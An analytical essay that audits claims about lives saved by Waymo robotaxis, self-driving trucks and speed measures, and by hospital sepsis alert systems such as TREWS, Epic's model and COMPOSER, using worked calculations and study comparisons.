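Waymo's benchmark for human drivers includes teenagers, drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, but a robotaxi may mostly take passengers from Uber drivers, who have reasons to be careful. A Waymo manager told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their personal cars, when asked in April whether it had brought any city closer to ending road deaths and serious injuries. Robotaxis should be compared with the average driver if Waymo succeeds in replacing personal cars, and with professional drivers if it mainly replaces taxis.

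In July 2026 the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans made that second comparison for New York. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles, but one and a half times as many crashes with a death or serious injury. It also described for-hire drivers as 14 times safer than the city's average driver.

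The worrying result was based on 3 Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. The researchers acknowledged that the data were limited and that Waymo's rate might be no higher than the for-hire rate. Waymo's confidence interval was much wider than the for-hire fleet's and contained all of it. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, replied that the claim was simply wrong. One of the three Waymo crashes was the red-light collision with the Tesla, in which the Waymo was standing still.

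City Journal identified a bigger problem: the two sides of the comparison used different definitions of a serious injury. The for-hire figures came from a different agency, which counted only injuries that threatened life or were likely to disable someone permanently, while the citywide figures included fractures and concussions. Across all New York traffic, there were about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one. The for-hire fleet had 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal. If its ratio had matched the citywide one, it would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would have been an eighth of the for-hire rate.

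The researchers retracted the safety comparison within weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). In their revised version, Waymos had 62% fewer injury crashes than for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (*War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, Nessen, 2026). An 87% reduction leaves almost exactly the one-eighth that City Journal gave.

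The choice of comparator changes the result, though by less than the first version suggested. The reduction in injury crashes is about 62% compared with professional drivers and 82% compared with all drivers. But Waymo's record comes from Phoenix and California, where the streets are very different from Manhattan's, and the company warns against applying results from one place to another. It tested eight cars in New York for seven months and reported no collisions, but each car had a trained specialist behind the wheel and the fleet was far too small to draw conclusions about injuries.

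For fatal crashes alone, the rates differ little. The for-hire data include 15 fatal crashes, or one for every 117 million miles, compared with one for every 136 million miles for Waymo.

### Newer cars, sober drivers, empty seats and remote help

Factors other than driving software may contribute to Waymo's advantage over human drivers, but the age of its cars explains very little of it. Waymo's cars are newer than average, and newer cars have better brakes and crash protection. However, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and still 90% lower than for recent models.

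Sobriety is harder to adjust for. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive, but a rough estimate is possible. The Washington site attributes 30% of the city's road deaths to drunk driving. If drunk drivers cause the same share of all injury crashes, which is probably too high, and do 1% of the driving, sober drivers would crash at about 71% of the average rate. Compared with that rate, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 75%, and its 95% reduction to 93%. Most of the reduction would remain, though a city could achieve the part that comes from avoiding drunk driving by other means.

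Some of the reduction in injuries may come from robotaxis driving empty, with no occupants to injure. Zipper reports that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Koopman reckons that robotaxis should therefore do about a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, which always carry at least a driver. Waymo accepts that this is part of the benefit but replies that its figures include people outside the car. Air bags also inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes that set them off fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats can't explain the 93% fall in pedestrian injuries either. Removing the driver does make one person safer on every trip, and an audit should count that as a real gain. It should count the empty miles as part of the extra traffic robotaxis would bring.

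Waymo's cars can also request help from a person at a remote centre. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim means little without information about this "human babysitting". She suspects that the remote operation contributed to an incident in December 2025, when many Waymos stopped during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked major intersections. Waymo says its staff give the car information when it meets something unusual, and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found the programme in line with industry practice. The crash figures already include the effect of remote help, so it matters more for forecasts and costs. If a company had fewer helpers per car as its fleet grew, its past safety record might no longer apply. The helpers' wages are also part of the cost of each death averted.

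Software changes pose a similar problem for forecasts. Koopman would restart the count of miles after every major update, since a new version could be worse than the last. Waymo answers that it tests each release before deploying it, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both are right, and a city that allows robotaxis would benefit from continuing to collect crash and mileage figures.

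### The Washington estimate again

Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Two research teams using different methods estimate the reduction at about 80%. Only Waymo has reported the 95% fall in serious crashes, but that fall is too large for any of the objections above to explain away. Waymo's cars probably reduce deaths too, because many severe crashes start with errors that the software doesn't make, but nobody has measured a reduction in deaths.

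The next table uses the 25 deaths of 2025 and 52 deaths of 2024, with several possible effects on deaths.

| Fall in deaths per mile replaced | 25 deaths, 7% of driving | 25 deaths, 10% of driving | 52 deaths, 10% of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

These figures may be too low because many crashes involve two cars, and replacing either with a robotaxi could prevent the crash. Waymo puts the average at 1.8 vehicles per crash, so replacing 10% of cars could affect up to 18% of crashes, which would nearly double every number in the table. The increase is probably smaller for deaths in Washington, because a car that kills a pedestrian is often the only vehicle involved. Any extra driving that robotaxis caused would also lower the figures.

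In a city with 25 road deaths a year, replacing all ride-hailing, but no other driving, with robotaxis that never killed anyone would avert only about two deaths a year. The figure would be almost the same if robotaxis reduced ride-hailing deaths by 85% or 95%. To avert many more, they would have to replace the cars that people drive themselves.

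## Robotaxis, extra travel and other ways to prevent road deaths

If self-driving cars replaced human-driven cars, people would probably travel further because they could read or sleep on the way. Transport researchers call this extra travel a *rebound effect*, and some critics think it could cancel out the safety gain. Replacing human drivers would also take many years, while a city can lower its speed limits within months.

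### How much extra travel would cancel the gain

Suppose automated cars cut crashes per mile by a share *s*, and total travel grows by a share *g*. The number of crashes becomes (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) times what it was before, so crashes fall only if:

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) < 1, which is the same as *g* < *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Zipper gives an example in which automated cars are 20% safer and total driving grows by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Even 25% more driving would cancel the safety benefit. If the cars cut risk by 80%, which is close to the fall in injury crashes that both Waymo and IIHS measured, driving would have to grow to five times its present level to cancel the benefit. Zipper's 30% growth would still leave 74% fewer crashes.

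Zipper's example is a fair warning about any company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. It is much too pessimistic for Waymo's injury crashes, but it might not be too pessimistic for deaths, since nobody has measured a reduction in them.

The condition assumes that automated cars do all the driving. If they take over only a share *a* of existing driving, and also do all the added driving, crashes fall when *g* < *a* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). With a tenth of existing driving automated and an 80% cut in risk, total travel could grow by up to 40% before the gain disappeared. With a 20% cut, it could grow by only 2.5%. Whatever share of driving is automated, the limit for each mile taken from a human driver is four extra automated miles in the first case and a quarter of a mile in the second. If human drivers do the added driving, the limits fall to 0.8 and 0.2 extra miles.

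The condition also assumes that risk per mile stays the same as traffic grows, although heavier traffic can slow cars and make crashes less deadly. *Impact of Transit Priority and Transit Autonomy on Vision Zero* (2026), a master's thesis, simulates traffic in Seattle. In one of its scenarios, automated cars and new bus lanes slow traffic enough to cut deaths by up to 35%.

### How much more people would travel

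Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined about 25 earlier studies of how automated cars would affect travel. On average, total miles rose by 5.95%, according to Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. The increase was 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for unshared ones. Growth of 6% would cancel the safety benefit only if automated cars were less than 6% safer per mile.

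Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of these studies are simulations that assume automation makes travel cheaper or less tiring, which almost always leads a model to predict more travel. Few of the studies used data on how people ride in real robotaxis, and some relied on travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of 5.95%, but the assumption itself seems reasonable, since most people would find a long commute easier if they could sleep through it.

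Other models predict much more travel. The economists Benjamin Shiller and Imke Reimers estimated how much Boston's commuters dislike driving, waiting and changing trains, then simulated a city where many people own self-driving cars. Shiller said in *Forty Per Cent More Driving* (Miller, 2026) that commuting mileage rose by 30% to 40% in the simulation, partly because people moved further from work. The model left out daytime trips and deliveries, which might also grow. If mileage grew by 40%, crashes would fall only if the cars were more than about 29% safer per mile. Cars that were 80% safer would still reduce crashes by 72%.

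### Empty miles

Part of the extra travel can already be measured. Robotaxis drive empty while they wait for a request and on the way to a pickup, and Waymo has to report these miles to California's regulator. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim) analyses 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo's cars had a passenger for 53.6% of the distance. The share was 36% in the first month and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025.

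At 56%, a robotaxi drives about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger. Someone who gives up driving for robotaxis therefore causes 79% more driving for the same trips. If the robotaxi is 80% safer per mile, the crashes from those trips still fall by 64%. But if it is only 20% safer, they rise by 43%. The general rule is that the reduction in risk per mile has to be larger than the share of miles driven empty, which is now about 44%. (Waymo's crash rate already averages full and empty miles, so multiplying it by total mileage does not count the safety of empty cars twice.)

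Riggs objects that Waymo's empty share fell from about 63% to 44%, and expects fleets to keep adapting in ways that simulations miss. But these records still show a 79% increase in travel for each private trip replaced, far more than the 5.3% that Naz and Mattingly found for shared cars. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a simulation may put only some of a city's trips in robotaxis or assume that strangers share rides, which few do in practice. Abdelhalim found an average of about 1.4 passengers a trip throughout the period, and little improvement in the empty share after mid-2025.

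A rider who switches from Uber to a robotaxi adds much less driving, because Uber drivers also drive without passengers. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for ride-hailing in New York. At those rates, the same trips would involve 15% more driving by robotaxi, and the robotaxi would have to be at least 13% safer per mile to offset the extra miles.

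### Riders who leave a train or bus

When someone takes a robotaxi instead of a train, no car leaves the road and the train still runs, so the whole risk of the robotaxi trip is new. The US had 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The next table applies that rate to 100 million miles of trips, with Waymo's current share of empty miles. It assumes that automated cars reduce deaths by the same share as other crashes, and that one more passenger on a train or bus adds no risk.

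| Earlier way of travelling | Deaths before | Deaths if robotaxis are 80% safer per mile | Deaths if they are 50% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Train or bus | 0 | 0.48 | 1.20 |

If robotaxis are 80% safer, switching from driving to a robotaxi reduces risk by more than switching from a train increases it. Robotaxis then reduce deaths as long as fewer than 64% of their passengers' miles would otherwise have been on public transport. If they are 50% safer, that limit drops to 11%. Trips that people would not otherwise have made also count towards these limits, just as trips switched from a train do.

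The example is slightly biased against robotaxis because public transport carries some risk, as does walking to the station. The effect could also grow over time if a transport agency lost passengers and responded by running fewer trains, which would push more people into cars. Shiller and Reimers expect public transport use in Boston to fall by only a little over 10%, because the extra cars would cause traffic jams. In their model, slightly faster trains were enough to recover the lost revenue.

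### What happened when ride-hailing arrived

Uber and Lyft also made car travel easier without requiring anyone to own a car, and researchers disagree about whether they increased or reduced road deaths. The economists John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that the arrival of ride-hailing in US cities was associated with about 3% more road deaths, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Driving on main roads increased, as did delays and new car registrations. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport or shared cars, which suggests that some new passengers had previously travelled more safely.

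Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021). They used Uber's records of how many rides people took in each neighbourhood, and estimated that ride-hailing had cut drink-driving deaths by 6.1% and all US road deaths by 4.0%. The benefits came mostly at night and at weekends. When they used only the dates when Uber arrived, as many earlier researchers had, they got inconsistent results.

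Anderson and Davis measured uptake better, since using only the date ride-hailing arrived counts a suburb with a few rides a week the same as a busy city centre. But comparing neighbourhoods could miss deaths that extra traffic causes elsewhere, and ride-hailing may have grown fastest in places that were becoming safer for other reasons. Both effects could also be real, if ride-hailing reduces drunk driving at night but adds traffic during the day.

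Switching from Uber to robotaxis would probably do more to reduce deaths from extra driving than to prevent drink-driving. If extra driving caused the whole 3% rise in deaths, the same driving by cars that are 80% safer would raise deaths by only about 0.6%. But drunk people who take an Uber are already not driving, so robotaxis would prevent more drink-driving only if they attracted people who would have refused an Uber. Lower fares might attract them, but Waymo has charged more than services with human drivers in San Francisco.

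### How much driving could automated cars take over?

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's total in about 45 minutes.

Waymo is growing quickly, however. The company says its cars had driven about 171 million miles in total by the end of 2025, and its *From the road* (2026) puts the total at more than 220 million by March. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week by late November, up from 3.9 million in the spring. At that rate, they account for about 0.01% of US driving. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about four deaths a year, so Waymo's cars can't currently be averting more than about four a year.

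If that mileage doubled every year, robotaxis would do a tenth of today's driving in about ten years. They would then prevent about 1,500 deaths a year, or 3.6% of the US total, if they had 80% fewer deaths per mile, drove the same share of miles empty as they do now, and carried only passengers who used to drive themselves. Ten doublings in a row is a lot to expect. FutureSearch also reports that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide in November, after California restricted them, and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

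Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, argue that neither robotaxis nor private self-driving cars will fully replace human drivers for some time. Robotaxis are expensive, so their owners need to keep them busy all day. A fleet large enough for the evening rush would have many cars idle at noon, so companies will probably buy fewer and leave the busiest hours to human drivers. Suburban families may also prefer their own car to waiting for a ride. Private self-driving cars would avoid these problems, but even if every new car were self-driving, only about a third of the cars on the road would be self-driving after five years.

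Trucks spend more of their time on long, predictable routes, and companies rather than families buy them. The consulting firm Steer estimated that self-driving trucks could prevent up to 490 deaths a year by 2035, according to Aurora's *Autonomous Trucking to Put $9 Billion Back in U.S. Consumers’ Pockets Annually* (2026). Aurora, which develops such trucks, commissioned the estimate. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* reports that the figure assumes accelerated deployment, with 170,000 self-driving trucks making up about 15% of the market.

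Crashes with large trucks kill about 5,300 people a year. If self-driving trucks replaced an average of 15% of truck traffic, the trucks they replaced would have been involved in about 795 of those deaths. To avert 490 deaths, self-driving trucks would have to cut that number by 62%. That is less than the 80% fall in Waymo's injury crashes, but Waymo's record comes mostly from cars on slow city streets, and a loaded truck on a highway takes much longer to stop.

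| Share of the truck market in 2035 | 30% fewer deaths | 62% fewer deaths | 80% fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 160 | 210 |
| 15% | 240 | 490 | 640 |

Steer's forecast assumes that uptake takes nine years to reach 15%, which is more realistic than the Washington counter's 10% from the first day. But each truck would have to drive about 194,000 miles a year, or 530 miles every day, which may be possible for a driverless truck because it doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest. Cheaper freight could also lead companies to ship more goods, though with a 62% reduction in risk per mile, deaths would still fall unless trucks drove more than about 1.6 extra miles for each mile replaced. Even the full 490 lives saved would be only about 1.1% of US road deaths.

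### If nobody broke the speed limit

Waymo's own researchers have estimated the benefit of getting drivers to obey the speed limit, a much simpler change. In *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025) used the sensors on Waymo's cars to measure the speed of free-flowing oncoming traffic in Phoenix and San Francisco on two dry weekdays. Between 33% and 49% of drivers were speeding, depending on the type of street.

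They then estimated deaths with a standard formula:

Deaths after ÷ deaths before = e^(0.08 × change in average speed in km/h)

If traffic slows by 5 km/h, the formula's exponent is −0.4 and deaths fall by 33%. The researchers divided drivers into 12 speed bands and applied the formula to each, because the fastest drivers cause a disproportionate share of the harm. They used the speeds of Waymo's cars for drivers who obey the limit.

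Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* estimates that full compliance with speed limits would cut deaths by 27% to 42%, depending on the type of street, and save about 82 lives a year, 75 in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco. The estimate includes only the effect of speed, not the effects of a self-driving car's other features.

An audit should treat the 82 as sceptically as any other headline claim, because it assumes that everyone complies. The estimate may also be too high if Waymo's cars drive more slowly than a careful person who keeps to the limit. It may be too low if people speed more at night or at weekends, when nobody was measuring.

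Speed cameras are one way to get some of this compliance. In a review that Campolettano and colleagues cite, cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles by 14% to 65%. If lives saved were proportional to the reduction in speeding, cameras on all the streets in the study would save 11 to 53 lives a year. Another way is *intelligent speed assistance*, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or holds the car to it. It has been compulsory in Europe since July 2024. In a US survey by IIHS, about half of drivers supported a version that prevents speeding. If a third of cars had it after five years and half of their drivers left it on, it would save about 14 lives a year in the two cities. The number could be lower if the worst speeders were the first to switch it off, or higher if cars that kept to the limit slowed the traffic behind them.

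### Effect, speed and cost

Lower speed limits have had mixed but often substantial effects. After New York lowered its default limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour, injuries fell by 39% on the affected streets compared with others. After Seattle made a similar change, the odds that a crash injured someone fell by 17% downtown compared with nearby cities, but did not clearly change elsewhere. Across 40 European cities that lowered limits to 20 miles per hour or 30 km/h, deaths fell by an average of 37%. Campolettano and colleagues collected these results, which differ enough to suggest that a city should not count on a 37% drop. Some cities probably also narrowed streets or enforced the new limit more strictly.

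Zipper points to Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis and have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher fees for drivers and stricter enforcement. In cities of that size, a single year without deaths is partly luck, but none of these measures depended on automation.

| Measure | Effect | Where it applies | Speed of deployment |
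|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | From no clear change in injuries to 37% fewer deaths | Every car on the affected streets | As soon as the signs are up |
| Speed cameras | 11–44% fewer crashes with deaths or serious injuries | Mainly roads near cameras | Quick, where the law allows them |
| Roundabouts | About 80% fewer crashes with deaths or injuries | Rebuilt junctions | One junction at a time |
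| Speed assistance | At most 27–42% fewer deaths on the streets Waymo studied | Cars that have it switched on | About a third of cars after five years |
| Robotaxis | About 80% fewer injury crashes per mile | Miles they take from human drivers | 0.01% of US driving so far |

The figure for roundabouts comes from the US Federal Highway Administration. Roundabouts and robotaxis have similar percentages because both are very effective where they exist but can't prevent crashes elsewhere. Washington DC had 25 road deaths in 2025, so a 10% cut across the whole city would avert 2.5 deaths a year, compared with two if perfect robotaxis replaced all of its ride-hailing.

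The cost per death prevented depends heavily on where a city uses a measure and which costs it counts. The next table uses assumed costs for illustration. The robotaxi's price is Shiller's rough guess, and its mileage is the current average for Waymo's fleet.

| Measure | Cost | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout where someone dies every 10 years | $2 million over 20 years | 1.6 | $1.25 million |
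| Roundabout where someone dies every 100 years | $2 million over 20 years | 0.16 | $12.5 million |
| Camera where someone dies every 4 years, 20% effect | $50,000 a year | 0.05 a year | $1 million |
| Speed assistance in one car, 30% effect, half of drivers use it | $100 over 180,000 miles | 0.00036 | $280,000 |
| Lower limits in Washington, 10% effect | $5 million over 10 years | 25 | $200,000 |
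| One robotaxi replacing private cars, 80% effect | $150,000 over 5 years | 0.0017 | $90 million |

Lower speed limits look cheap in the table partly because it omits drivers' time. Washington's drivers cover about 3 billion miles a year, or 150 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. If lower limits made their trips 1% longer, they would lose 1.5 million hours a year. At $15 an hour, that would raise the cost per death averted from $200,000 to about $9 million. This may still be worth paying, especially since lower speeds also prevent injuries, but it is not obviously cheap. The table also omits the time drivers lose to cameras and speed assistance, although there may be less reason to count time they lose only because they can no longer break the law.

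The $90 million figure for a robotaxi is misleading in the other direction, because it treats the entire price of the car as spending on safety. Passengers pay mainly for the journey, and would otherwise have paid for another car or a driver. An audit should count only what the robotaxi costs beyond the transport it replaces. If the company saves more on drivers' wages than it spends on sensors, software and remote staff, the extra safety adds no cost.

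## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to a hospice, according to government figures quoted in Strata Decision Technology's *Advancing Sepsis Care* (2026). The main treatments, antibiotics and fluids, seem to work better when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with 4% higher mortality. In a group where 12% of patients die, that is about one extra death for every 200 patients treated an hour later.

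The early signs of sepsis, such as a slightly faster pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. Alert software therefore combines a patient's pulse, temperature, blood tests and other records into a risk score, and warns a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. The warning can save a life only if staff have not already recognised the sepsis, somebody reads and believes the warning, and the patient then gets antibiotics sooner. Even then, the earlier treatment may not change the outcome, because most people with sepsis survive without an alert and some of those who die are already too ill for faster antibiotics to help.

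### 886 lives at one Florida hospital

*A Florida hospital is using Palantir to catch sepsis earlier* (TechSpot, June 2026) reported that a system built with the software company Palantir had helped save an estimated 886 lives at Tampa General Hospital since August 2022. Tampa General Hospital (2025) had earlier credited its "Sepsis Hub", built with Palantir, with saving over 700 lives. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated.

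*A Real-Time Monitoring Innovation for Sepsis Screening and Early Management*, by Patel, Bull and other hospital staff, describes the screening tool that began in August 2022. The tool checked patients' records against 16 fixed criteria and ranked those at risk for a nurse to review. According to Siwicki, in *Tampa General tech decreases sepsis early death rate from 6% to 4%*, the hospital built its warning system on technology from GE, a different company from Palantir. A count of lives saved that starts in August 2022 therefore seems to credit Palantir with lives saved by a simpler GE tool, if either tool saved them.

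In the first six months, 11.04% of sepsis patients died, compared with 13.52% in the previous financial year. The 886 lives work out at about 230 a year. To save that many at the rate of improvement measured in those six months, the hospital would need about 9,300 sepsis patients a year. If the death rate had since fallen to half of the earlier 13.52%, the hospital would need about 3,400, which is more believable for one that monitors 1,000 patients at once.

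A hospital's sepsis death rate can fall without anyone being saved if the hospital diagnoses more mild cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients and 135 die. It then looks harder and finds 250 more patients with milder cases, 10 of whom die. The death rate drops from 13.5% to 11.6%, and applying the old rate to the new total gives 24 "lives saved", although the same people would have died without the extra diagnoses. Strata, which sells hospital financial software, reports that the number of patients identified as having sepsis rose significantly from mid-2022. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, raises this problem for Massachusetts, where recorded sepsis cases more than tripled in a decade.

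The hospital also changed its staffing and routines, not only its software. It put specialist nurses on the sepsis programme day and night, and doctors' use of a standard set of sepsis orders rose from 27% to over 70%. Its chief medical officer, Peggy Duggan, told Siwicki that the technology would not have worked without the staffing and new routines. The patients may well have benefited, but a hospital that bought only the software should expect a smaller benefit.

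### Epic's model in Michigan

Hundreds of US hospitals have installed a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to deal with about seven false alerts for each correct one. The model's score for ranking patients by risk was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

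Later research suggested that even some correct alerts came too late to be useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Doctors who order this test usually suspect an infection already, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion.

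In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found ranking scores between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, so the Michigan result no longer fairly describes Epic's product. However, most of the new version's alerts were still false, and its performance varied a lot between hospitals.

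### The 18% fall credited to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has the most widely quoted result. In a study published in 2022, it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the researchers took 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared deaths between those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours and the rest. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%).

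Others soon reported this as an effect of the software. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is helping doctors identify and treat sepsis hours earlier* (2022) said that patients were 20% less likely to die "because" the AI caught symptoms earlier. Announcing that more of its hospitals would use TREWS, Cleveland Clinic (2025) wrote that the system's performance and high use "led to" an 18% reduction. After the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in 2026, 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System* reported that the system "is reducing sepsis mortality rates by 18%".

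Every patient in the 2022 comparison was in a hospital that used TREWS, so the study cannot show how many would have died without it. It compares patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not, and a quick response may be a sign of better care in general. The next table uses invented numbers to show how patients whose alerts got a quick response could die less often even if the alert had no effect. In the well-staffed ward 12% of patients die and in the overstretched ward 20% die, whether or not anyone confirms the alert.

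| | Alert confirmed quickly | Deaths | Not confirmed quickly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward | 800 | 96 | 200 | 24 |
| Overstretched ward | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| Both | 1,200 | 176 (14.7%) | 800 | 144 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 18.5% lower among patients with a quick confirmation, almost exactly the TREWS result, because most of them were in the better ward. A difference this large requires a big gap between the wards. If their death rates were 16% and 20%, mortality would be only 9% lower among patients with a quick confirmation. Better care could therefore easily explain part of the TREWS result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

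Differences between patients could also bias the result. Someone with textbook symptoms gets a quick confirmation, while someone with a puzzling illness may wait longer and do worse regardless of the software. Doctors may also hurry to the sickest patients, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. The researchers adjusted for how ill people were, but this may not have removed the bias.

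Duggan made a similar comparison at Tampa General, where 7.5% of patients who received the recommended care died, as did 23% of those who did not receive it. A checklist is unlikely to prevent two-thirds of sepsis deaths, and patients who missed parts of the recommended care probably differed in other ways.

### COMPOSER in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments before and after they introduced COMPOSER, a model that can label a case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. Mortality was 10.3% among the 5,065 sepsis patients seen before the change and 9.5% among the 1,152 seen in the five months after it.

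The researchers report a larger reduction, 1.9 percentage points, because they compared the 9.5% who died with the 11.4% their statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER. The model accounted for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were. The difference amounts to 22 lives in five months. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) quotes one of the researchers as estimating that about 60 lives are saved a year.

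| Comparison | Lives saved in 5 months | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| With mortality before COMPOSER | 9 | 23 |
| With the forecast | 22 | 55 |
| With the forecast, 95% confidence interval | 3–40 | 9–100 |

A forecast is reasonable because the five months ran from December to April, and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But more than half of the benefit depends on the forecast. Deaths clearly fell at only one of the two hospitals.

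The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1,120 over the study. In earlier tests, 20% of its alerts were correct, and at that rate it would have flagged about 225 patients with sepsis. To save 22 of them, the alerts would have had to prevent about 10 deaths per 100 of these patients, when only about 11 in 100 sepsis patients would have died without the alerts. The flagged patients may have been unusually ill, or more of the alerts may have been correct than in the tests. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project made staff more aware of sepsis, which could have helped patients the software never flagged.

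### What randomised trials have found

Of 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only three measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts. These were the TREWS and COMPOSER studies and a randomised trial in a Thai hospital.

In the Thai trial, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. The median wait was only four minutes shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes instead of 50, partly because the hospital was already fast. Another randomised trial, with 598 emergency patients, combined a warning from Epic's system with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

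If each hour saved cuts deaths by about 4%, the pharmacist scheme would prevent roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 patients, of whom 120 would otherwise die. The Thai alert would prevent fewer than one. Antibiotics would have to arrive about five hours sooner to cut deaths by 18.7%. The 4% comes from comparing patients who happened to wait different lengths of time, so it may be too high or too low, and the benefit may be bigger given the result for days out of hospital. But neither trial gives much support for an 18.7% reduction.

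Two other trials did find fewer deaths with a sepsis alert. One had only 142 patients. The other, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in December 2024, covered about 60,000 patients on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on the alert at different times, in random order, and patients' risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with it. That alert followed simple fixed rules and used no machine learning. The large trial of software that reads nurses' notes also found fewer deaths, but that software looks for any kind of deterioration. Sepsis alerts can save lives, but a hospital thinking of buying an AI system should ask whether it would save more lives than an alert based on simple rules.

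### An audit for one hospital

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 120 of them die. A salesperson who applied the 18.7% reduction to all 120 deaths would promise to save about 22 lives a year.

The TREWS result applies only to patients whom the software flags before treatment and whose alert gets a quick response. Cleveland Clinic says the research on TREWS covered more than 17,500 sepsis cases. The comparison of deaths used 6,877, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the share flagged before treatment. If these patients are as likely to die as the others, they account for 48 of the deaths.

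Response rates to sepsis alerts vary widely. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that clinicians evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts, while response rates for most systems are between 6% and 45%. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model. The next table assumes that software and support cost $200,000 a year. Its third column also assumes that half of the TREWS result reflects better care in general.

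| Alerts that get a response | Deaths averted a year, full TREWS effect | Deaths averted a year, half the effect | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.1 | 4.0 | $25,000–$50,000 |
| 45% | 4.0 | 2.0 | $50,000–$100,000 |
| 13% | 1.2 | 0.6 | $170,000–$340,000 |

Even the best result is little more than a third of the promised 22. It is also generous, because a clinician can evaluate an alert without confirming it within three hours. (COMPOSER's 17% already reflects the alerts that nurses dismissed, so it needs no such correction.)

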